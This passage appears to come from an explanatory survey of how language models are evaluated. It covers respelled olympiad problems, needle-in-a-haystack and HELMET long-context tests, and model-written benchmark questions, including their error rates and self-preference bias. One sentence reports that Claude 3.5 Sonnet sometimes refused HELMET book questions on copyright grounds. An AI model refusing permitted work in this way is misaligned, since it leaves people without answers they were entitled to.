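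The drop from 59% to 48% could have several causes, and Khouja and colleagues checked some of them:

- They removed the example sentences, so that the problems were unsolvable by reasoning. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, against 2% of the respelled ones. In one case it simply translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh.
- They tried five problems that were not yet online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 25% to 20% and GPT-4o from 16% to 9%, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation.
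- They split the unfamiliar words into single letters for one multilingual model, in case the usual division into tokens was the problem. This did not help. The model scored under 9% even on the originals, however, so it had little room to show an effect.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) refines the first check by deleting individual examples from such problems and recording which questions depend on them.

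### Are the respelled problems harder for people?

These checks don't rule out the simplest explanation, that strange spellings make a problem harder for anyone. To test this, Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 people who spoke only English and had a university degree. They randomly gave each person either the original or a respelled version of one of six easy problems. These people didn't know the languages in the problems, so lower scores on the respelled versions would have to come from added difficulty.

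Their average score fell 5.7 points, from 21.7% on the originals to 16.0% on the respelled versions. In the same comparison, the average model's score fell 12.8 points, from 27.8% to 15.0%. Khouja and colleagues conclude that models benefit from having seen the original languages, but accept that the unfamiliar spelling may explain part of the drop.

The human result is very uncertain. After adjusting for which problems people received, Khouja and colleagues estimate a drop of 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 12 points. The results also vary a lot from problem to problem.

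| Language | Change for people (points) | Change for models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Warlpiri | +4.8 | −19.0 |
| Umbrian | −7.1 | −11.3 |
| Kabyle | −15.7 | −4.4 |
| Tariana | −7.1 | −9.9 |
| Ligurian | +1.9 | −27.8 |
| Amele | −11.7 | −4.5 |

People lost more points than the models on Kabyle and Amele. On average the models lost 7 points more than people, but with only six problems the standard error of that difference is almost 7 points, so it could easily disappear with six other problems.

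The paper also gives a second set of figures for these six problems, probably from a later group of models. In this set, the average model's score falls from 45% to 37%, and reasoning models' scores fall by 5.8 points, the same as people's. So there is no sign that losing knowledge lowers reasoning models' scores on easy problems beyond the effect of the added difficulty.

It is not clear how far this applies to the harder problems. The volunteers struggled even with problems meant for children aged 10 to 14, and only half of them did better than guessing. They also seemed to spend less time on the respelled versions, so their scores may have dropped partly because they gave up, which a model might not do in the same way.

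Comparing languages gives better evidence that respelling keeps models from using prior knowledge. Odd spelling alone should lower scores about as much on a Navajo problem as on a Japanese one. But the largest drops were in widely spoken languages, at 59 points each for a Japanese and a Finnish problem and 57 for an Italian one, and some respellings of the Navajo problem raised scores. Among the harder problems, the drop grew with the number of speakers. Part of this may be because models start with higher scores in widely spoken languages, which leaves more room for a drop. Still, a drop of more than 50 points is hard to explain by odd spelling alone. LingOly-TOO probably removes an advantage from prior knowledge, but the size of the drop overstates that advantage.

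### Languages described only by their rules

LingOly-TOO shows the model examples of each language, but in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues described invented languages without giving any examples of the output. They wanted to test the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns of text, such as which words tend to appear together, so they chose rules that go against those patterns.

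In one task, the model writes a story in a language made of letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might produce such pairs just because they appear in the prompt, so a control prompt lists the same pairs but asks for an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's typical output, rare pairs made up 57% of letter pairs in the invented-language stories and 0.2% in the control stories. Llama-3, which had no training in following instructions, showed no clear difference.

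In another task, the model adds an irrelevant verb to every verb in a text and marks it with the ending -qw. All the models chose less closely related verbs when explicitly instructed to make the added verb unrelated to the original.

The hardest tasks were translations with about 15 rules for vocabulary, tense and word order, and some endings changed meaning from one part of the system to another. GPT-4o and Qwen3 did fairly well on a version written in letters. A second version had slightly more rules and used digits and punctuation marks, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. On this version, Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65, where 1 is the most similar. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo-2 and Llama-3.

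A search of eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from the prompts and answers found only one, in unrelated contexts, so copying is a poor explanation for Qwen3's occasional perfect translations. The study is good evidence that some models can apply rules they have only read about, but much weaker evidence of reliability. Zimmerman and colleagues set out to show that such behaviour exists, so they looked for results better than random strings would give. None of the models they tested was among the newest in 2026.

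### Unusual input and useful knowledge

One objection to all these tests is that invented material is unusual, so a low score may reflect the strangeness of the text rather than weak reasoning. The evidence suggests this depends on what the evaluator invents. In SynthWorlds, plausible names like Derek Veylan and Metronis did not lower scores once the model had the right articles. Respelling a language probably lowers even people's scores by a few points, and GPT-4o's translations got much worse when the symbols became unfamiliar. An evaluator who wants to test reasoning should therefore invent names and facts but keep the language normal, or have people solve both the normal and altered versions, using many more than six problems.

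The second objection is that prior knowledge is useful in some jobs, and a test that removes it fails to measure much of what the customer is paying for. A translation agency that wants a model that knows Welsh would learn more from the original olympiad problems than from the respelled ones. The knowledge that helped models find their way to Brussels would also help them search the real web.

Other jobs resemble the fictional worlds, such as answering questions about a company's internal documents, which are full of people, projects and product names that no public text mentions. A model that answers questions about Toronto well may do worse on these documents, and the SynthWorlds results suggest that the search system is the most likely weak point. PhantomWiki's articles are a poor substitute for such documents because they are short and never contradict one another. A company could instead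 use the SynthWorlds method by taking public documents of the same type as its own, renaming everything in them, and comparing how well its search system finds the real and renamed versions.

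## Facts hidden in long documents: needle tests and HELMET

A company may want to put hundreds of pages of internal documents into a single prompt and ask a model about them. The most text a model can take in at once is its context window, measured in tokens. By 2024 many models had windows of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and developers needed to know whether the models could use the whole window. Most relied on the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a program hides one sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and the model has to report the fact in that sentence. The best-known version, created by Gregory Kamradt in 2023, hides a sentence about San Francisco among essays by Paul Graham.

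### How RULER extended the test

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built a family of 13 such tasks at the chip company NVIDIA. In the simplest ones the needle links a keyword to a number, as in "the secret number for harbour is 48213", and the question at the end asks for harbour's number. The others make this harder or replace it:

- Distracting needles: the text also gives secret numbers for other keywords. In the hardest version it consists of nothing else.
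- Several values: harbour has more than one number, and the model has to list them all.
- Several questions: the model has to find the numbers for several keywords.
- Tracing: lines such as A = 731, B = A and C = B lie scattered through the text, and the model has to name every variable that equals 731.
- Aggregation: the text is a long list of words, and the model has to name the most frequent ones.
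- Question answering: the paragraph with the answer lies among paragraphs picked at random from the same dataset.

Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models with 500 items per task at each of six lengths. The table shows some of the models' average scores across all 13 tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Advertised window (tokens) | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
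| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | 95.5 | 87.4 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,000 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 128,000 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 53.7 |
| LWM-7B | 1 million | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 |

Nearly all these models had close to perfect scores on the simple needle test. To summarise the decline, Hsieh and colleagues gave each model an "effective length", the longest text at which it still scored above 85.6%. They chose that threshold because it is what the older Llama-2-7B scored on short texts. Only about half of the models had an effective length of at least 32,000 tokens. The threshold is arbitrary, though. At 64,000 tokens, GLM4-9B scored 86.7% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.7%, so GLM4-9B had twice the effective length because of a two-point difference.

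The models' errors were more informative than their average scores. When the text consisted entirely of needles, Yi-34B often returned the number of a neighbouring keyword, as if it had found the right part of the text but not the right line. In a word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, over 80% of Yi-34B's output was copied from the solved example in the prompt. A small Mistral model sometimes answered with words that are common in English, such as "the" and "a", instead of counting.

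Hsieh and colleagues intended the tracing task as a proxy for following a person or thing through a text, and the word-counting task as a proxy for summarising. They acknowledge that they could not check either assumption because they lacked realistic long tasks that were easy to score. They recommend RULER as a convenient check, not a replacement for more realistic tests.

### Why developers adopted needle tests

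A program can make a needle test of any length by adding more filler. The program also sets the answer and its position in the text, so nobody has to read or annotate a document.

Realistic tests had none of these advantages. The longest documents in several older datasets had between 10,000 and 33,000 tokens, far too few to test the new models. Summaries were also hard to score. The usual method, ROUGE, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a summary that repeated one sentence hundreds of times and still scored 12.3 points, not far below the roughly 17 that good models scored.

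Researchers still use RULER routinely. *PolicyLong* (2026) uses it to test a method of training models on longer texts, and *ChampionKV* (2026) to test a method of compressing what a model stores about its prompt. It suits this kind of work because a compression method that makes a model miss needles has clearly done damage, though a perfect score is much less informative.

### HELMET's validity check

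Yen and colleagues, at Princeton University and Intel, tested whether needle scores predict performance on other tasks. They ran 59 models on seven categories of task. One is synthetic recall, with tasks mostly from RULER. The others are question answering over retrieved passages, answering with citations, ranking passages by relevance, learning a classification from many examples, answering questions about books and film scripts, and summarising novels and legal cases.

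The table shows results at 128,000 tokens for seven models from 2024. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Simple needle test | Questions over retrieved passages | Ranking passages | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
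| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 100 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2-57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Yen and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the synthetic and realistic tasks at this length for 35 of the models, all trained to follow instructions. The simple needle test had no correlation above 0.8 with any realistic category, and the RULER average had correlations below 0.85 with all of them. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 across the categories. They conclude that simple synthetic tasks poorly predict real-world performance.

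"Poor" is slightly too strong a word for correlations of this size, which are also uncertain because they come from only 35 models. Scores on the realistic categories did not correlate closely with one another either. Citing sources and learning from examples, in particular, correlated weakly with most other categories, so no single test could have predicted them all.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's needle score looks wrong. A model that does so well on the realistic tasks can probably find a number in an essay. Hsieh and colleagues had also measured 94.4% for it on the whole of RULER, while Yen and colleagues got 65.3% at the same length. The prompt or the version of the model may explain the gap. One wrong score like this can noticeably lower a rank correlation. If a test ranks 35 models perfectly except that it puts the second-best in thirtieth place, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.89.

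Yen and colleagues also criticize RULER because Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on it than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. They have no human judgments of the models to compare with, so they rely on the expectation that larger models usually handle long texts better. But Hsieh and colleagues found the same order, and the smaller model also did slightly better on HELMET's own questions about retrieved passages, so the larger model may really have been worse at this length.

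### Ties at the top and bottom

According to Yen and colleagues, the correlations are weak mainly because most models scored either about 100% or about zero on the simple needle test. The test therefore could not distinguish between models within either group.

Ties like these limit a rank correlation even if the test never scores a worse model above a better one. Suppose a test correctly divides 35 models into a better and a worse half but gives every model in the same half the same score. Its rank correlation with the true order is 0.87. If the best 28 models pass and the other 7 fail, the correlation is only 0.69. A needle test could therefore be highly relevant to real work and still predict performance on it badly because the test is too easy.

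Adding distracting needles spread the scores over the whole range from 0 to 100%, and the tasks that had them correlated better with the realistic tasks. Yen and colleagues put four of the better predictors into HELMET's synthetic category. Because they chose these tasks after seeing the correlations, the tasks will probably predict somewhat less well for new models.

### Why retrieved passages predicted better

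Questions about retrieved passages were the best predictors. Yen and colleagues built each item from a question in an existing dataset and the Wikipedia passage that answers it. They filled the rest of the prompt with passages that did not contain the answer, using a search system to find the ones most similar to the question.

Suppose the question is when a certain town's harbour bridge opened. The search system returns paragraphs about the town's other bridges, the harbour's opening and the bridge's last repair, all with dates. These are harder to ignore than a paragraph about butterflies, so the model has to read closely to find the one with the answer. Even good models make mistakes, which spreads out the scores. Models' scores on HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages, had an almost linear relationship with their scores on questions about novels.

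Difficulty may not be the only reason. Questions about Wikipedia passages and questions about novels both involve ordinary prose and short factual answers, so some agreement between their scores is unsurprising. Models also already know many facts from Wikipedia. In SynthWorlds, this knowledge added about 20 points when models had no articles to read. A model that knows more will often be better at other tasks too.

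### Realistic datasets are still datasets

HELMET's realistic tasks are much closer to real use than finding a secret number, and some include questions that people typed into a search engine. But Yen and colleagues adapted the tasks heavily. They cut books off at the chosen length, filled the ranking task with equal numbers of good and bad passages, and replaced category names with arbitrary numbers so that models could not guess the categories from their names. GPT-4o graded the summaries and some of the answers.

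On HELMET, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 7.2 for ranking passages and 12.6 for questions about books and scripts, well below much smaller models. According to Yen and colleagues, this was mainly because it ignored the required format. It often answered the question directly instead of ranking the passages, and it sometimes refused to answer because of copyright. They argue that following instructions matters in real applications. That is true for a program that expects a ranked list, but a person who only wanted the answer might have found the response useful despite its low score. HELMET's correlations are between synthetic datasets and more natural ones, and whether these scores predict performance in people's actual work remains untested.

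### Finding a fact and using it

A needle test also misses part of the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models can solve and inserted filler between the facts at the beginning and the question at the end. In a separate run, they had the model recite the facts. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from the multiple-choice exam MMLU word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

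Even filler without words could cause failures. In one example, 25,000 blank spaces separated three simple equations from a question about them. The model copied out all the equations correctly but then wrote that there was not enough information to solve them.

Results for the commercial models varied widely when the filler was blank spaces. GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points on GSM8K but hardly any on MMLU. Gemini improved on GSM8K, while Claude 3.5 lost between 39 and 68 points on MMLU. Having GPT-4o write out the relevant facts before solving the problem raised its results on RULER by up to 4%.

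### Saturation in 2026

*CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Llama-3-8B that differ only in how they encode each token's position. At 32,000 tokens, all three scored between 97% and 99% on RULER's needle tasks, with and without distractors. Their scores for summaries were 21.8, 18.6 and 32.8, so the needle tasks alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the third version.

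Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests are poor proxies for real use, but their results are more mixed. At 64,000 tokens, the three model variants they tested scored 96.0%, 89.3% and 99.7% on the task with distracting needles, and they ranked in the same order on summaries. The study also compared only variants of one small model.

Another of their examples probably reflects a broken test item rather than a weakness of synthetic tests in general. On a task that requires looking up an entry in a long file, all three versions scored 6.2% at 8,000 tokens, 12.8% at 16,000 and about 25% at 32,000. Scores would double with the length and barely differ between versions if the full file had about 130,000 tokens and the evaluation cut it to fit, usually removing the entry.

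A generator can also make the search much harder. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) asked models to find the only run of five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order in a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings. A harder version adds eight decoys, each an alphabetical run with two strings swapped. Another version uses words from real documents and somewhat longer runs. The table shows the percentage of items solved with reasoning set to high.

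| List and decoys | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings, scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings, decoys near the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Document words, no decoys | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Document words, scattered decoys | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Document words, decoys near the target | 93 | 68 | 56 |

Newer versions of all three models have since come out. The limit of 16,000 output tokens also caused many of the failures. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 solved 92% of the items without decoys, though the higher limit barely helped with scattered items. When shorter strings put 60,000 entries into a prompt of the same length, its score fell from 92% to 10%, so the number of prompt tokens alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

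Jain and Velingker attribute the collapse on random strings to the scattering of the decoys, and suggest that real words give models clues that random strings lack. But the effect is suspiciously large. Five random strings can be ordered in 120 ways, 10 of which are one swap away from alphabetical. A list of 26,000 strings therefore contains about 2,000 of these near misses by chance, so adding eight more as decoys should make almost no difference. The models may react to the decoys in some unexpected way, but a mismatch between the lists and the answer key would produce the same scores. A short program could settle this by searching every list for ordered runs.

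Jain and Velingker did not compare their scores with performance on realistic tasks. Among 2024 models, harder needle tasks predicted that performance better because the models' scores on them differed more. But a task on which the best three models score 0%, 1% and 2% is no more useful for choosing between them than one on which they all score 100%.

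## Test questions written by language models

A program that fills templates can build a needle test that checks whether a model finds a date in a long report, but it can't write a question about what the report implies. A language model can write such questions about almost any document, but no formula computes the answers. The model that writes the question usually writes the answer key too, and it can get either one wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 added irrelevant clauses to GSM-Symbolic questions, for instance, both auditors classed most of the resulting questions as ambiguous. Most model-written items are exam questions, but evaluators also have models write scenarios that test conduct.

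### From a textbook to a test

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, describe FLAME, a system that turned 84 textbook chapters into 1,854 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance, and the model fees came to $515. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them. The steps are typical of such systems:

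1. Source documents: an expert chooses the textbooks, and a program extracts the text of each chapter. It leaves out the exercises so that the writer can't copy them.
2. Question writing: Gemini summarises the chapter and plans a solution with several steps. Only then does it write a question that needs those steps, with four possible answers and "None of the above".
3. Answer checking: Claude receives the question, the planned solution and the chapter, and looks for errors in each step. Gemini repairs questions that fail, and the system drops a question after three failed repairs.
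4. Removal of duplicates: a program compares the meaning of the questions from each chapter and deletes any that are too similar to an earlier one.
5. Removal of easy items: in trials, easy and medium questions hardly separated the models, so Islam and colleagues kept only the categories meant to be hard.
6. Human spot checks: experts solve a sample of the questions themselves and compare their answers with the key.

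Planning the solution first makes the checker's job easier. For a question about the price of a bond, the plan might be to discount the interest payments, discount the final repayment and add the two. Claude can check each step instead of solving the problem from scratch.

Most of the 2,080 drafts passed on the first attempt. Duplicates were a bigger problem than failed checks, at least in corporate finance, where the program deleted 104 of about 790 accepted questions.

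### What a spot check can establish

The experts spent about 24 minutes on each question. In random samples, they found that the answer key was wrong for 3 of 100 machine-learning questions, none of 80 in corporate finance and none of 22 in personal finance. All three errors involved a missing or misapplied constant in a theorem.

Islam and colleagues call this significantly better than GSM8K and MMLU, for which other researchers have found error rates of 5% and 6.5%. The samples are too small to support that claim for each subject. Three errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%, and no errors in 22 are compatible with a rate of up to about 13%.

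The experts also checked 88 questions where Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had given a different answer from the key, since a strong model's answer may be right when the two differ. They found only two wrong keys. But the same two models wrote and checked the questions, so this sample can't reveal mistakes that both of them make.

A simpler system made more errors. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b write questions from textbooks without a second model to check them. Of the 120 questions they reviewed, nine had a wrong answer or were badly formed. One was whether "the text", which the models taking the test are not given, mentions that the protective film on a metal can repair itself. FLAME has a separate step that removes such references.

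Some evaluators have models do the spot checks as well. *SPM-Bench* (2026), a generated test about a type of microscopy, had four models rate 200 of its questions from 1 to 5. GPT-5.5 gave an average of 3.86 and Qwen 3.6 Max gave 4.74. Such ratings depend heavily on the rater, and even a high one doesn't show how many answers in the key are wrong.

### Testing for memorised items

Islam and colleagues also tested whether models had memorised the FLAME questions. They hid one of the wrong options and had the model guess it from the question and the options that came before. A model should rarely produce the exact wording of a wrong option unless it has seen the item, even if it can work out the right answer. To make exact matches meaningful, they used only questions whose options were numbers, formulas or at most five words long.

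Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the hidden option much less often on FLAME than on three older benchmarks. Islam and colleagues conclude that FLAME is robust to contamination, but the questions were new, so no model could have memorised them yet. The team plans to publish the questions, and this result is weak evidence about whether models will memorise them after that.

Another weakness of the comparison with older benchmarks is that a model can sometimes guess the fourth option from the first three, without having seen the question before. For example, if the first three are 1755, 1756 and 1757, it can guess 1758. Islam and colleagues suspect that patterns like this explain the few correct guesses on FLAME. They could also explain some of the correct guesses on the older benchmarks, so the gap may not be due to leakage alone.

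### New versions of CondaQA and DROP

Even if the answers are right and the items are new, generated questions may be easier than human-written ones. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo recreate two human-written reading tests, DROP and CondaQA, from the same kind of Wikipedia passages. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and CondaQA questions are about what a negation implies.

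In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. Other versions of each passage reword the negation, remove it or change what it applies to, for example so that the guitar burns too. A model that relies on superficial cues will probably get at least one version wrong.

GPT-4-Turbo did badly when given the same instructions as the original human writers. Gill and colleagues rewrote the prompts over several rounds, had the model write eight questions per passage, and used further prompts to filter the questions. One of the researchers then judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid, meaning they followed the original guidelines.

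Sixteen language-technology researchers compared generated questions with human-written ones. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the originals. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. There were only 31 or 32 questions of each kind, so the gap was two questions for CondaQA and one for DROP. The researchers judged the generated questions valid about as often as the human-written ones, but the samples are too small to show that the generated ones were better.

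To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only the generated items that one of the researchers judged valid. They paid three people to answer each question and kept the questions on which at least two agreed. The table shows accuracy on CondaQA and F1 scores on DROP, in per cent.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
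| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions are less creative or follow patterns that models can exploit. The generated CondaQA questions were shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human-written ones.

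The DROP result is weaker than it looks because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7% on that sample but 83.1% on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, close to its 84.8% on the generated version. So for GPT-4o, at least, the generated questions were about as hard as ordinary DROP questions. This is a respectable result for the generator, since DROP's makers accepted only questions that an older model could not answer.

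Some of the gap on CondaQA may come from the filtering. Gill and colleagues removed invalid and ambiguous questions from the generated set but did not filter the originals the same way. But ambiguity can't explain most of the models' mistakes on the originals, because people answer about 92% of CondaQA correctly.

The generated version of CondaQA was not easier in every respect, either. When a model had to get all four versions of a passage right, GPT-4o scored higher on the generated version than on the original (47.7% vs. 37.2%), but Llama-3.3-70B scored lower (36.4% vs. 51.2%).

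Gill and colleagues also conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human ones even for ranking models. On DROP, however, the five models rank in the same order on both versions. On CondaQA the order changes a lot, and GPT-4o moves from last place to first. But the generated CondaQA has at most 59 questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, and all five models are within 8 points of each other. GPT-4o's score of 84.1% also seems to come from a different selection of questions. No whole number of correct answers out of 59 gives that score, but 37 out of 44 does, and 44 is the number of questions with all four versions intact.

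### The choice of writer

GPT-4-Turbo was the only model that wrote questions in that study. Majurski and Matuszek had 13 models write questions about the same passages, 100 from each of 12 datasets. They then tested 13 models on each set of generated questions and on the human-written questions that came with the passages. The table shows the rank correlation between the generated and human-written tests for some of the question-writing models.

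| Writer | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.923 | 0.676 |
| Five writers mixed | 0.907 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.890 | 0.478 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.797 | 0.434 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.753 | 0.456 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.736 | 0.500 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.418 |

Stronger models do not always write better test questions. The small Llama-3.1-8B was better than GPT-4.1 at writing multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1-mini put so much detail into its questions that nearly every model answered almost all of them correctly, so the questions did little to distinguish the models. Longer questions were generally easier in this study, but the easier CondaQA questions were shorter than the originals. Length alone is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty.

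With only 13 models, the true correlation behind a measured 0.736 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The order of the writers in the middle of the table therefore means little, but Llama-3.2-3B is clearly worse than the best writers.

Llama-4-Maverick may also have had an advantage because it rewrote the human-written questions and invented their answer options. The original questions often made no sense without their passage and had no wrong options. Majurski and Matuszek report that two other rewriting models gave almost the same results, which makes it less likely that this advantage explains Maverick's lead.

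Majurski and Matuszek write that their findings hold for both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but the correlation was lower on open-ended questions for 10 of the 13 writers, often much lower. Open-ended answers need a language model as judge, and its mistakes may partly explain the drop. Mixing several writers is a good option for someone who doesn't know which one to trust. For multiple choice, the mixture of five came closer to the human-written test than 12 of the 13 writers did alone.

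### Two experiments on search systems

Companies often want to test a whole system instead of a single model. One such system is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages in the company's documents and a language model uses them to answer questions. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested whether generated questions lead to the same choices as human-written ones. They used two public datasets and two from the software company Pega, whose questions had been typed into its assistants by employees and other users. For each dataset, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions, each from a single document.

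To measure agreement they used Kendall's rank correlation:

Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

The first experiment compared four search settings with the same answering model. The search returned up to one, five or ten passages, or always exactly ten, however poor the match. Agreement between the rankings from the human and generated questions was moderate to high, with an average τ of 0.84 when the score counted exact phrases shared with the reference answer and 0.67 when it compared meaning.

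Four settings form only six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means that five of the six are in the same order. A random order would do at least that well 17% of the time. The result is more convincing because it held across four datasets, but the test was fairly easy, since more passages usually led to better answers on both kinds of question.

The second experiment kept the search the same and compared five answering models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. This time the generated and human-written questions often ranked the models differently. For some datasets and scores τ was negative, meaning that models that did worse on the human-written questions tended to do better on the generated ones.

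van Elburg and colleagues think the main reason is that the questions differ. A person asks how many state parks there are in Virginia, and the answer depends on the year. GPT-4o asks which award a certain actor won at a certain festival in 2009. Models differ in how they handle a vague question, and a test without vague questions can't measure that. In the first experiment the same model wrote all the answers, so these differences had no effect on the ranking.

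Writing style may also explain part of the disagreement between the rankings. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers for the generated questions, so a score based on shared words could favour GPT-4o. Style can't explain all of it, because the rankings also disagreed on scores that don't use a reference answer.

The human benchmark also includes answers that began as model output, because experts made the reference answers for the two Pega datasets by editing responses from the company's own assistants. This could have contributed to the disagreement, but with five models, van Elburg and colleagues can't separate its effect from that of other causes.

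Even for search settings, one score failed, with an average τ of only 0.08. It measures whether the most relevant passages come first. Generated questions usually needed only one passage, because GPT-4o had written each from a single document. For most sets of human questions, the single-passage setting did clearly worse. A company that relied on this score with generated questions might conclude that it needs only one passage, and its users would get worse answers.

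Generated questions can be as hard as natural ones, or harder. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested 13 models on retrieved documents that conflict, using 27 natural conflicts and 282 generated ones. The models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the generated ones, a difference that could be chance. But their answers stuck less closely to the documents on the generated conflicts, scoring 68.4% compared with 82.7% on the natural ones. The comparison covers only average scores, and two tests with similar averages can still rank the models differently.

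### Tests that favour their own writer

A model may also score too high on a test it wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured this with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote the texts then judged the translations. The table shows each model's average rank, where 1 is best.

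| Writer and judge | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define the bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the others give it. For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 = −0.55. A negative number means that the model ranks itself better than the other two do. The measure can't show which ranking is right, because the true quality of the translations is unknown.

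To separate the effects of writing and judging, Xu and colleagues had an unrelated scoring program judge the translations instead. Claude's bias shrank from −0.55 to −0.09 and Gemini's from −0.26 to −0.12, but GPT's only from −0.29 to −0.24. So judging caused most of Claude's bias, while writing caused most of GPT's.

The bias from having a model write the test texts seems to come from repetition. In languages they know poorly, the models reuse a few phrases, and 22% of Gemini's texts in these languages were badly repetitive. A model translates its own repetitive texts better than other models do.

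Xu and colleagues measured four possible remedies:

- Writing only the source text, without a reference translation, did not remove the bias. On Bemba, Claude's even grew from −0.62 to −0.76.
- Keeping the 50 most varied texts out of 200 helped. With the separate scoring program as judge, the bias was −0.17 for Gemini, −0.20 for GPT and +0.05 for Claude, compared with −0.24, −0.30 and −0.21 for the 50 most repetitive texts.
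- Writing the texts in English and translating them into Bemba or Aymara brought the bias to 0.15 or less in either direction.
- Using the three models to rank only weaker ones gave consistent results. All three put Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third.

They also tried the method on open-ended chat prompts and report that the bias is close to zero in English and Korean. This holds for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT, whose self-ranking deviated by about −0.2 in both languages, about as much as in Bemba.

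*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that 8 of 20 judge models preferred their own, 9 preferred those of other models and 3 showed almost no preference. Evaluators therefore have to measure each judge's bias instead of applying a standard correction.

Multiple-choice and maths questions need no judge, but the answer key can still favour the model that wrote it. If a model forgets a minus sign when writing the key and again when taking the test, it gets the point, while a model that solves the problem correctly does not. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SILENCER* that such shared errors were the largest source of bias. They had seven models write maths and general-knowledge tests, and divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. On its own maths test, a model's relative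 score was on average 0.10 higher than on the human-written MATH, and on its own general-knowledge test it was 0.06 higher than on MMLU-Pro.

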